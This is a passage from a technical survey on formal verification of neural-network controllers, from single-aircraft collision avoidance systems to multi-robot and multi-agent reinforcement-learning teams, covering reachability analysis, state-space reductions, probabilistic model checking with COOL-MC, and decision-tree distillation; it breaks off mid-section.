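Their program starts with every cell in which the system begins to give advice and follows the transitions forward, second by second. If it never reaches a collision cell and the set of reachable cells eventually stops changing, the aircraft are safe for all time. This forward search is the counterpart of the backward search that decides AG not-bad.

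They extended the work in Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which adds HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns. The three analyses compare as follows:

| System | Cells | Questions to the network verifier | Processor time for these | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, first paper | 3.65 million | 32.8 million | 175 hours | safe within the assumed accelerations |
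| VerticalCAS, second paper | 653,600 | 52.5 million | 5.5 hours | safe, with some room for pilot variation |
| HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | 14.8 billion | 227 hours | safe at two fixed speeds and exact turn rates |

Only the first of the three cell counts includes a separate copy for each previous advisory. The large drop in time for VerticalCAS comes mainly from replacing Reluplex with ReluVal, which took about a fiftieth of the time per query.

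The second paper tests how much the pilot's acceleration may differ from the nominal value. With no deviation, the two aircraft are always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they come horizontally close. With a deviation of up to 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation is 101 feet, one foot more than the limit. With up to 6, the proof fails, possibly only because of the over-approximation.

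HorizontalCAS was much harder to verify, although its networks are just as small. Turning makes the equations nonlinear, and the bounds were so loose in the usual distance and angle coordinates that Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks on x and y coordinates. They also assumed that the controlled aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder flies straight at 185. Under these assumptions, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart at every tick once they are at the same height. The distance between them can change by at most 193 feet in half a second, so the proof also covers the time between ticks.

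Slightly larger deviations in the turn rates made this proof fail. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to give advice earlier and more often, and proved the new ones safe with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not verify safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Adding a 5% error in the measured position made the network analysis about a hundred times slower, and they again could not prove safety.

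Bak and Tran's counterexamples for ACAS Xu are consistent with these results because they concern different networks and whole ranges of speeds. Many of them involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, which HorizontalCAS never faces at its fixed speeds. For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran's backward search started from 1,267,200 parts of the set of collision states. When they fixed the speeds at the HorizontalCAS values, they needed only 38,400 parts and proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. Most of the saving comes from running the networks on rounded inputs instead of bounding their outputs over cells.

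All of these studies have only one learned controller. The other aircraft follows a simple assumption about its flight and does not react.

### What newer tools have achieved

VerticalCAS has remained a common test case, including for CTL formulas limited to a fixed number of steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) argues that approximation errors prevent earlier closed-loop tools from proving safety for all time from every state where a collision is still avoidable. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs hold for all time, but they cover encounters that start at the edge of the system's range and assume narrow limits on how the aircraft move. The 2024 paper avoids analysing the dynamics and the network together by building on an existing proof of which manoeuvres are safe.

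Other recent work improves the bounds themselves. CLIPPER, the program in *Closing the Loop*, treats the dynamics as further nodes of the network, so linear relaxation can follow how the state and the action depend on each other across several time steps. Its authors tested it on 12 standard problems with neural controllers. These are times in seconds for four of them, compared with OvertPoly and with CORA, which represents the network and the dynamics as sets with curved boundaries:

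| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | not supported | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | not supported | no result |

The requirement holds in eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. On the problems that both support, CLIPPER was at least 3.5 times faster than OvertPoly and the other mixed-integer tool in the comparison. CORA was faster on the unicycle and two navigation problems, probably because CLIPPER reports its results as axis-aligned boxes, which fit badly when the set of reachable states rotates. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor problem or a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables.

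These programs follow one set of starting states for a fixed number of steps and do not produce a finite model. But the cell-by-cell construction needs a single step of the same calculation, so better bounds help there too. In the gap example, joint bounds made two extra cells unnecessary. A model for all time still needs this one-step calculation for every cell a run may enter.

### Controllers with memory

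So far, the action has depended only on the current observation. A controller with memory can output different actions at the same gap, so the cells must also divide its possible memory states.

VerticalCAS already stores the previous advisory, which has nine possible values and so multiplies the number of cells by nine. If a slow pilot may still be following any advisory from the last three seconds, the model must store three advisories, which have up to 9³ = 729 combinations. With this delay, Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer prove safety, because the system may keep reversing its advice while the pilot follows an outdated advisory. They could prove it again with a rule against reversing more than once, but the program then also had to count reversals.

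A recurrent network has a much larger memory. It stores a list of real numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it at each tick using the latest observation. Each number adds a dimension to partition. If the follower's network stored 64 numbers and we divided the range of each into only ten parts, our four gap cells would become 4 × 10⁶⁴ cells.

Most of these cells describe situations that never occur. Suppose the follower's memory holds the previous gap. If that gap was between 1 and 2 m, the present gap is between 1 and 3 m, so a remembered gap of 1.5 m cannot occur with a present gap of 5 m. A program that bounds the gap and the memory separately may still include this combination, and the controller's action in that case can produce a spurious crash. In a real recurrent network, nobody knows in advance which combinations are possible.

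Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to avoid the partition. One extracts a finite-state machine from the network, but the methods for this scale exponentially with the number of stored values. The other copies the network once per time step and analyses the copies as a single network without memory, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of steps grows.

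They propose an estimate instead of a proof. Their program collects hidden states from runs of the trained controller and trains a classifier to recognise which hidden states can really occur. It then estimates how often such states lead to an undesired action for a given observation, with a stated error and confidence. The result depends on the classifier and covers a single decision. For a team, the program checks each agent separately and reports the worst result, so it would not detect a collision between two robots whose actions each count as acceptable on their own.

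## How the state space grows with a team of learned controllers

The follower in the gap example had one variable and one neighbour. Suppose instead that five identical robots share a floor and each has four variables: two coordinates, a speed and a heading. If we divide each variable into ten intervals, one robot has 10⁴ cells and the team has 10²⁰ joint states.

Verifying such a team requires a network verifier to bound the controllers' outputs, a model checker to search the joint states, and enough memory to hold the BDDs that store the model. These time and memory requirements grow at different rates, so a method that reduces one may not reduce the others.

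### Joint states and network queries

An explicit checker that examined a billion joint states per second would need about 3,000 years to examine 10²⁰. A symbolic checker might need far less time, but only if its BDDs stay small. Burch and colleagues used one to verify a pipeline with 10²⁹ states.

The number of network queries depends on what each controller observes. Under a decentralised policy, every robot acts on its own observation, so the verifier needs bounds only over the cells of that observation. Identical robots share one network and therefore one set of results. The times in this table assume one query per cell and the speed that Julian and Kochenderfer reached on HorizontalCAS, about 18,000 queries per second on one processor:

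| Inputs to the network | Cells to bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| the robot's own four variables | 10⁴ | under a second |
| the same, and one neighbour's | 10⁸ | 1.5 hours |
| the same, and two neighbours' | 10¹² | 1.75 years |
| all five robots' variables | 10²⁰ | 175 million years |

A network that takes only the nearest neighbour's variables stays in the second row however large the team becomes, but a central network that steers the whole team starts in the last row.

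Halving the width of every cell multiplies the 10⁸ queries by 256 and the number of joint states by 2²⁰, about a million. Coarser cells lower both counts but add spurious steps, which make more of the remaining states reachable.

For example, in the four-cell model of the follower, which used interval arithmetic, a run that starts with a gap below 2 m can reach all four cells, including the one for gaps of 5 to 10 m. The real gap on such a run stays below 4 m, because beyond 2 m the next gap is 0.5d + 1 + w, which is below 4 m whenever the current gap d is. The real robots therefore use only three cells. With five separate pairs of such robots, the real gaps stay within 3⁵ = 243 joint cells, while the model reaches all 4⁵ = 1,024.

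### Networks inside the model checker

The separate queries would be unnecessary if the model checker could work directly on the network's arithmetic. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) wrote a trained network with 20 hidden neurons in nuXmv's input language. The network distinguishes two types of leukaemia from gene measurements, and they checked how large the measurement errors could be before the diagnosis changed. They considered only whole-percentage errors, and nuXmv found none up to 11% that changed the diagnosis of a correctly classified test case. They used nuXmv's SMT solver because they expected BDDs to run out of memory.

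In a follow-up, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, measured how the original method scales. It created a separate state for each combination of input errors and output class. For a network with four inputs and two classes, this gave:

| Largest error | Error combinations | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
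| 1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 7 minutes |
| 2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | 3.8 hours |
| 10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | 24 hours |

Their new version leaves the error as an unknown in the formula. The model then has three states, and each of these checks takes 15 seconds or less. However, the formula must now cover the possible errors that the states covered before. Naseer and colleagues write that it may become too large to check for properties that cover a large range of inputs instead of small errors around one example. In those cases, they fix some or all inputs at sampled values, which can miss rare violations. Both studies also concern single decisions by one network, with no motion and no second agent.

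Bryant's 1991 result on multiplication is the usual explanation for why BDDs represent such arithmetic inefficiently. He proved that a BDD for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) vertices in any variable order. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised this lower bound to 2^(n/2)/96. For 64-bit numbers, the two bounds are 256 and about 45 million vertices.

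But both factors in that product are variables, while a trained network's weights are constants. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a single neuron with n yes/no inputs and integer weights can be represented by a BDD whose size is at most proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The BDD tests the inputs one at a time, so its nodes only have to distinguish different running totals. With 100 inputs, weights between −10 and 10, and a threshold between −1,000 and 1,000, W is at most 2,000 and nW is at most 200,000, so the BDD for one neuron is manageable.

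The graph can become too large when several neurons share the same inputs, because it must encode all their running totals at once. Three neurons can have up to 2,000³, or 8 billion, combinations of totals, and practical networks have hundreds of neurons. Bryant's bound becomes relevant again if the equations of motion multiply two variables, such as speed and turn rate.

A cell model keeps this arithmetic out of the BDD because NuSMV receives only a table of which cells lead to which. Network queries have to fill in that table before a BDD can compress it.

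How well the table compresses depends on the network. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) notes that almost all Boolean functions need BDDs of exponential size, as do some very simple formulas. A trained network is not a random function, and it often assigns the same action to neighbouring cells, which makes the table easier to compress. Mutual observation makes compression harder. If five robots drive in a line and each observes only the one ahead, listing the variables robot by robot keeps interacting variables close together. If all five observe each other, there are ten interacting pairs, and no order keeps them all close.

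### Swapping and shifting robots

If two identical robots trade places, the team can do exactly what it could do before, with the names exchanged. A model checker can therefore store just one state from each group of joint states that differ only in which robot is where. Five robots can be arranged in 5! = 120 ways, so this symmetry reduces 10²⁰ joint states to about 8 × 10¹⁷ at best.

The saving is much larger when there are many robots and few cells. Twenty robots on the four-cell ring have about 10¹² joint states, but only 1,771 combinations of counts if all that matters is how many robots are in each cell. Learned controllers usually need many cells per robot, so the saving is smaller for them.

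The requirement must not single out a robot, and all the robots must run the same network. These conditions may not be enough if the network's output depends on the order of its inputs. Suppose a network slows the robot down according to 0.6 times the distance to the first neighbour on its input list plus 0.4 times the distance to the second. With neighbours at 2 m and 4 m, the sum is 2.8 or 3.2, depending on which neighbour comes first. Swapping the two neighbours changes the robot's action, so merging the two states could make the model checker miss a collision. Sorting the neighbours by distance before they enter the network removes the problem, as does using a network designed to ignore their order.

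Shifting the whole team is another symmetry, which Antuña and colleagues used to shrink the model of the alpha algorithm. For a learned team, this symmetry requires networks that take relative positions as inputs. A network that receives absolute coordinates may behave differently in different parts of the floor, even if the task is the same everywhere. Walls and other fixed obstacles also break the symmetry. On an open or wrap-around floor, measuring all positions from one robot removes two of the 20 variables, which leaves 10¹⁸ joint states with the same number of cells per variable.

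Rotation is harder to use because ten heading cells do not line up with a square grid under a quarter turn. The alpha model had only four headings on its square grid, so a quarter turn mapped every cell and heading onto another.

These reductions are exact, which limits how much they can shrink the state space. Kim and colleagues report that lossless abstractions typically reduce a model by up to a factor of ten and leave it too large for practical verification.

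### Steps that do not affect each other

If robots move one at a time, the model also contains every order in which they might move. When five robots each take one step and none affects another, there are 120 possible orders, all ending in the same joint state. Together, these orders pass through 2⁵ = 32 joint states, including the first and last. Partial-order reduction explores a single order, which visits only six. This requires the steps to be independent, meaning that no step changes what another does or whether another is possible. The formula must also not depend on the skipped states, which rules out the operator X.

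A controller that observes its neighbour usually fails the first condition. Suppose the follower is 4 m behind the leader, and the leader drives 1 m. If the leader moves first, the follower sees a gap of 5 m and drives 1.5 m, which leaves 3.5 m. If the follower moves first, it drives 1 m, and the final gap is 4 m. The checker therefore has to examine both orders. It can still skip orders for robots that are out of each other's sensor range, so the method works best for a scattered team, where collisions are least likely. The method doesn't help when all robots move at the same tick, because the model has no alternative orders to skip.

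Real independence can save much more, as recent work on counting specifications shows. These specifications constrain how many agents satisfy a condition, but not which ones. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute controllers for such tasks, with a guaranteed probability of success, in *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL*. Their agents move along a line of 100 cells under random disturbances. In one task, fewer than half of the agents may be in one zone at a time until at least a third are in another.

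The standard method stores one number for every joint state. At eight bytes per number, four agents need 0.8 gigabytes and five need 80, but the researchers' computer had 16. They avoid the joint table by considering one sequence of events at a time. A sequence specifies which agents are in which zone at each tick. No agent influences another's motion, so the probability of a sequence is a product with one factor per agent. For n agents, the program therefore needs 100n numbers per sequence instead of 100ⁿ.

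The number of sequences then becomes the bottleneck. An earlier method based on the same idea ran out of memory beyond eight agents. Qiu and colleagues store repeated factors only once and drop very unlikely sequences, which can only lower the guaranteed probability. This cut memory use almost tenfold at eight agents. On two simpler tasks, in which all agents had to stay inside a zone, memory use and running time grew roughly linearly from 3 to 18 agents.

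Requirements such as "at least half" take more computation to check. If a program goes through 18 agents in order and stops as soon as it has counted enough, it has to distinguish one case for "all 18 agents", 18 cases for "at least one" and 48,620 for "at least nine". So the requirement can make the computation grow quickly even when the agents are independent.

These results do not apply to a team whose agents avoid collisions by observing each other. In Qiu and colleagues' method, each controller uses only its own agent's state and the team's progress on the task. If an agent's action also depended on a neighbour's position, the probabilities would no longer factorise. The program also designs its own controllers rather than checking trained ones.

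### Checking one robot against a model of the others

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the proof instead of compressing the joint model. Let M₁ and M₂ be two robots, let A be a simpler model of the second, and write M₁ ∥ M₂ for the two running together. For an ACTL formula P, the rule is:

- If M₁ ∥ A satisfies P,
- and A over-approximates M₂,
- then M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P.

It works for the same reason as other over-approximations. The second condition must hold whatever M₁ does, because M₂ reacts to it.

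A line of followers shows how much this can save. Each robot uses the network from the gap example, and w is now the distance that the robot ahead drives. Let A contain only the assumption that the robot ahead never reverses, so w ≥ 0. The first check is that the gap then stays at 1 m or more, which follows from the earlier calculation for a single follower. The second is that the robots satisfy A, which they do because a ReLU output is never negative. If the front robot doesn't reverse either, these two small checks prove that a line of any length is free of collisions. For 20 robots, a direct model with four cells per gap would have 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, joint states.

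An assumption that leaves out something the neighbour can do leads to a false proof. Suppose a bolder follower drives 0.5d − 0.2 metres per tick, and an engineer assumes that the robot ahead always drives at least 0.5 m. From a gap of at least 1 m, the next gap would be at least 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 m, which looks safe. But if the robot ahead stops, a gap of 1 m shrinks to 0.7 m. Recordings of the neighbour's usual behaviour can also omit actions it can take, so a pairwise check that estimates the other robots from simulation runs does not satisfy the rule. For a learned neighbour, the assumption has to come from bounds on its network's output over every observation it may receive.

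An assumption can also be too broad to be useful. If A lets the neighbour drive anywhere at full speed, the neighbour can ram the first robot, and no controller passes the check. Sirigineedi and colleagues could let their model's teammates do anything because they checked only which cell one aircraft chose, not whether any aircraft collided. Robots that avoid each other need a more specific assumption, such as "the other robot keeps to its right when we meet", and each robot may satisfy that assumption only because the other does.

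Such circular reasoning is valid for safety properties if the proof advances one tick at a time. Suppose that whenever both robots have stayed on the right through tick k, each also stays on the right at tick k + 1. If both start on the right, neither can be the first to leave it. The same argument fails for liveness properties. If each robot is guaranteed to move only after the other has moved, both can stand still forever without violating either guarantee.

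*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls finding suitable assumptions the main challenge of the approach. Programs can construct some of these assumptions by learning and refinement. Researchers first developed these techniques for finite automata and later extended some of them to probabilistic systems and systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour.

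### Teams of any size

A proof about a team of five robots may not hold for a team of six. Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every team size. No algorithm can decide this for all systems, but some systems have a cutoff, a team size whose result also applies to every larger team. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) proved that cutoffs exist for one class of systems and added the technique to the model checker MCMAS.

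Their 2015 study of the alpha algorithm, which found a cutoff of three robots, shows how such a search works. Every robot is a copy of one template with a finite set of local states. The model keeps the few robots that the formula mentions and replaces all the others with one abstract agent. This agent records which local states at least one of the others occupies, but not how many robots are in each. When one of these robots leaves a local state, the abstract agent allows the state either to become empty or to remain occupied.

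The abstract model includes the behaviour of every larger team, so if a formula about all paths is true in the model, it is true for all those teams. If the formula is false in the model, the program looks for a cutoff, a number c such that c real robots can reproduce everything that c − 1 real robots and the abstract agent can do. Ordinary model checking of teams up to size c then determines whether the formula holds for teams of every size. Comparing the two systems took about nine minutes for the alpha algorithm, but the search may never end for other swarms, because some have no cutoff.

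This method needs finite templates because the abstract agent's state is a set of local states. A template with k local states gives the abstract agent 2ᵏ − 1 possible states. Dividing a learned robot's variables into 10⁴ cells makes its template finite, but the abstract agent then has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible states. A "true" result would still apply to the real robots, but a "false" one might be spurious for every team size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also say their method cannot handle collision avoidance, because it assumes a finite environment.

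Verification is harder when the system is probabilistic. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2022), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, also use finite templates and abstract away the number of agents. They knew of no cutoff results for stochastic systems, and their procedure does not always reach an answer.

Some methods allow infinitely many local states. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) mentions an extension of the cutoff results to such templates for one class of systems, although the procedure stops without an answer if it finds no cutoff. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) let a neural network process each agent's observations, while hand-written rules determine which actions are available. Two checks then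 determine whether a formula about all paths holds for every team size. One uses the m agents that the formula mentions, and the other adds an abstract agent that represents all the rest.

In exchange, the formulas can cover only a fixed number of steps, and the agents' interaction is restricted. An agent can tell which actions were just performed, but not who performed them or how many agents did. It cannot directly observe its distance from a particular neighbour, and a collision-avoidance controller needs that distance.

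The researchers tested the method on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Guarding costs an agent two health points, and resting earns one if somebody else is on guard. If nobody is, everyone loses three. The network has one input and two hidden layers of four neurons. They asked whether some course of the game keeps two given agents alive for a certain number of steps, and also timed this check for larger colonies:

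| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 61 s |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 133 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 2.3 s | 4.3 s |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 3.4 s | 18 s | 96 s |
| 6 | 5.1 s | 18 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

Two agents can survive two steps but not three. With three or more agents, survival is possible at every horizon tested. This makes sense because a guard loses two points per step, and it takes two resting agents to earn them back. The method settled the question for all team sizes by checking only the two- and three-agent games. Without it, six agents with a tiny network were already too many to check over four steps, as the last row shows.

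Checks with the abstract agent were slower. With three agents modelled individually, checking five steps took 37 minutes, and checking six exceeded the one-hour limit. These checks tested whether all the modelled agents survive on every path. This property fails after a single step, because every agent may choose to rest.

Cutoffs can also apply to swarms with faulty robots. *Towards the formal verification of correctness and robustness of robot swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) describes checking whether a swarm still works whenever the share of faulty robots stays below some limit.

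### How far each reduction reaches

For the five robots with 10²⁰ joint states, the reductions give these results when their conditions hold:

| Reduction | What the learned team must satisfy | Joint states left |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping robots | one shared network that ignores the order of its neighbours | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Shifting the team | relative inputs and no fixed obstacles | 10¹⁸ |
| Swapping and shifting | both of the above | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
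| Partial order | robots that take turns and do not observe each other | no saving if all observe each other |
| Assume-guarantee, in pairs | an assumption that covers everything the other robots can do | 10⁸ per pair |
| Cutoff | a finite template, or short horizons and very limited interaction | those of the cutoff team |

All of these reductions are sound under these conditions, but the symmetries only divide the total by a fixed factor. The remaining state space is still about eight million times larger than the 10⁹ states that explicit checkers can handle, and adding a sixth robot multiplies it by more than a thousand. Of the reductions here, only assume-guarantee reasoning makes an explicit search feasible for five robots that all observe one another, because it reduces the number of robots in each check. Checking a pair, at 10⁸ states, is useful only if someone finds an assumption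 about the other robots that is broad enough to be true and narrow enough to rule out a crash.

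## Checking policies in discrete worlds: direct queries and decision-tree copies

Some environments are already finite. Machines in a job shop, trains between stations and characters in a board game can only be in a limited number of situations, so there is no need to divide the state space into cells. Each state is a single input to the network, so running the network once gives its action there, without the output bounds needed for a cell of real-valued inputs.

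### Asking the network in every reachable state

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The model leaves the choice of action open. A trained network π settles it, so the system moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′).

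The result is a Markov chain, which is a transition system with a probability on every step and no choices left.

A program can build this chain from the initial state. It queries the network for an action, adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

Suppose a network replaces robot 1's rule on the four-cell ring. At gaps 1 and 2, robot 2 now advances with probability 0.8, stays in place with probability 0.1 and leaves the ring permanently with probability 0.1. At gap 3, robot 2 waits, as before. The robots start at gap 3, where the network outputs "advance", so the program adds gap 2. The network outputs "advance" there too, which can lead to gap 2 again, gap 1 or the end of the run. If it also outputs "advance" at gap 1, the program adds gap 0, which is a collision.

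Let xᵢ be the probability of an eventual collision from gap i. Then

x₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.1, x₂ = 0.8x₂ + 0.1x₁, x₃ = x₂.

The solution is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.25, so a run from gap 3 ends in a collision a quarter of the time. If the network outputs "stay" at gap 1 instead, no step leads to gap 0, so the program never adds it. The collision probability is then zero, and the CTL formula AG g≠0 is true. These two statements are equivalent in any finite chain because every step in the chain has a positive probability. The proof needs only three runs of the network, however large the network is.

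*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that builds such chains for trained networks and passes each one, with a PCTL formula, to the probabilistic model checker Storm. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation would estimate it from sampled runs.

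### How much the policy shrinks the model

"Naive" model checking, as this literature calls it, builds the entire decision process with every action in it. COOL-MC leaves out the actions that the network never takes and the states that only those actions reach. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, this made the following difference for single agents:

| Environment | States in the full model | States under the trained policy | Time to build the chain |
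|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s |
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s |
| Two moving obstacles, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min |
| Two moving obstacles, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 min |
| Two moving obstacles, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min, then the check failed |

The taxi's policy keeps it to a few routes, so the chain omits most of the full model. In the obstacle task, the obstacles move regardless of what the agent does, and the agent can end up anywhere, so the chain for the 10×10 grid still contains all 100³ arrangements of one agent and two obstacles. The policy removes about three quarters of the transitions, reducing them from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough for Storm to finish a check that had previously run out of memory. Building the chain took almost 14 times as long as checking it.

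Naive checking also leaves the actions open, so it finds the highest or lowest probability that any controller could achieve, rather than the trained controller's own probability. In the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) reports that the best possible controller always gets the chicken across, while the trained network succeeded 70% of the time. The naive result shows what the task allows, and the gap between the two results is due to the training.

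COOL-MC can also account for coarse sensors. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. COOL-MC runs the network at each of the three levels and allows every resulting action at all three. This puts choices back into the model, so Storm returns a best and a worst case. The construction is an over-approximation like the ones for continuous cells, except that COOL-MC can run the network on every member of the group.

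### Teams of networks

A team needs one addition, a wrapper that presents several networks to the model builder as a single policy. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, adds a variable to the state that records whose turn it is, and the wrapper asks only that agent's network. For agents that act at the same time, Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, give each network its own observation of the state and combine the answers into one joint action. Some of the results were:

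| Team | Naive checking | States under the trained policies | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four machines in a job shop, acting together | 10.3 million states, out of memory | 11,479 | two machines take the same job: 22% | 1 h 47 min |
| Three trains, acting together | 217 states | 13 | crash: 0 | 8 s |
| Three coin collectors on a 4×4 grid, taking turns | not reported | 199 | collision: 36% | 47 s |
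| End of a Pokémon battle, taking turns | 31.5 million states, out of memory | 6,720 | agent uses its last healing potion: 65% | 7 min |

In the train example, where training went well, the chain contains no crash, even though each train has a 5% chance of a malfunction at any step. The trained networks get all three trains to their destinations with a probability of 0.99, and Storm found that no controller could do better.

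The coin collectors are the closest of these examples to a team of robots. They lose if two of them collide, which still happens in more than a third of games. Because the chain has only 199 states, this figure has no sampling error, and a designer could trace which moves cause the collisions.

These tests also show that the number of agents is a poor predictor of difficulty. In one game, agents take turns choosing between two slot machines. Naive checking handled 23 agents, with 100 million states, while Gross checked teams of more than 100. But the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states, because the networks' choices left hardly any branching. In the full Pokémon battle, which has two agents and a great deal of chance, the program hadn't finished after 24 hours.

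When agents act simultaneously, the model builder calls the wrapper once for every joint action in each state, so the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a version of the dining philosophers, where neighbours at a round table share forks, each agent either eats or thinks, so n agents require 2ⁿ calls per state. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues reached 18 agents, or 262,144 calls per state, and the model for 19 was too large to load. Seven robots with five possible moves each would need 78,125 calls per state. This growth comes from the way the builder works, since one output from each network is enough to determine the joint action.

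### Where exactness ends

The result is exact only if the chain is built from the controller that will actually run. Many training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability and then samples an action from those probabilities. COOL-MC originally always took the most likely action instead, and both team versions do the same. Gross and Spieker tested the difference in Crazy Climber, a game in which a climber has to dodge falling objects. The probability of being hit was 0 when the policy always took the most likely action, but 1 when it sampled its actions as the real policy does. Even an action that the network takes only 1% of the time will happen sooner or later in a long game.

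Their correction includes every action that the network might take, weighted by its probability π(a|s):

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s, a, s′).

For Crazy Climber, the corrected chain has 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and the analysis took 22 minutes instead of 2.5. A team that always takes the most likely action when deployed doesn't need this correction.

The method also requires controllers without memory. With a recurrent network, the chain would have to include the hidden state, which consists of real numbers, so the chain would no longer be finite.

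The model of the world may also be wrong. COOL-MC lets a user train a network in one simulator and verify it in a separate model written in the PRISM language, without assuming a formal relation between the two. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), the model sorts patients into 716 groups with similar measurements. The check is exact for these groups, but the paper warns that the verified policies may not carry over to real patients, whose condition varies within each group.

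Finally, the chain must fit in memory. Five drones on a 20×20 grid can start in 400⁵ (about 10¹³) arrangements. If the check has to cover all of them, the program cannot even list the initial states.

### Copying the network into a tree

A model checker would not have to query the network if someone could write the network's behaviour as a short list of rules. A decision tree is such a list. It applies a series of yes/no tests to the observation, such as "is the gap below 2?", and each series of answers leads to a leaf that specifies an action. The `case` block for robot 1 on the ring is a tree with one test. Distillation means training a decision tree to imitate the network.

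The obvious way to copy a network into a decision tree is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) point out that the tree's mistakes take it into states that the network never visited, so the recordings don't cover them. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the tree as the controller, labels each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times.

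The other problem is that some mistakes lose far more reward than others. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy agrees with the expert in every state except the only one where it can turn toward the goal, so it gets no reward. Another policy disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward. Agreement with the expert would rank the first policy far above the second. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while the unweighted method needed 7,967.

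They then checked a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but an SMT solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. After the researchers added one rule, the solver proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses. The proof covers continuous positions and speeds because the tree divides them into regions where the game's equations are linear.

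This proof is about the tree. The original network did not fail from the same starting position, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it failed from others. They solve this by using the tree as the controller and discarding the network.

Training trees for a team is harder because each tree has to account for the other trees' mistakes. Suppose two defenders must guard two targets. An intruder is after one of them, but only the defenders know which. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *MAVIPER* that trees trained separately both concentrated on the true target. Their joint method grows all the trees one level at a time and predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do. With this method, the defenders usually attended to different targets.

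In most settings, an agent's tree, at most six questions deep, achieved at least 75% of the network's performance. MAVIPER is also meant to produce trees that replace the networks, but the paper only measures their performance and proves nothing about their safety.

### Drones that exchange messages

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use trees differently. They check the trees but want to draw conclusions about the networks, which still fly the drones.

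Their drones move on a 20×20 grid and have 200 steps to find three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays still or moves one cell. It can see targets up to two cells away and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. The networks are recurrent, so COOL-MC's method doesn't apply to them directly. Farooq and Iqbal also reject COOL-MC because they consider it limited to single agents, but both of its team versions had already appeared.

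The analysis has four stages:

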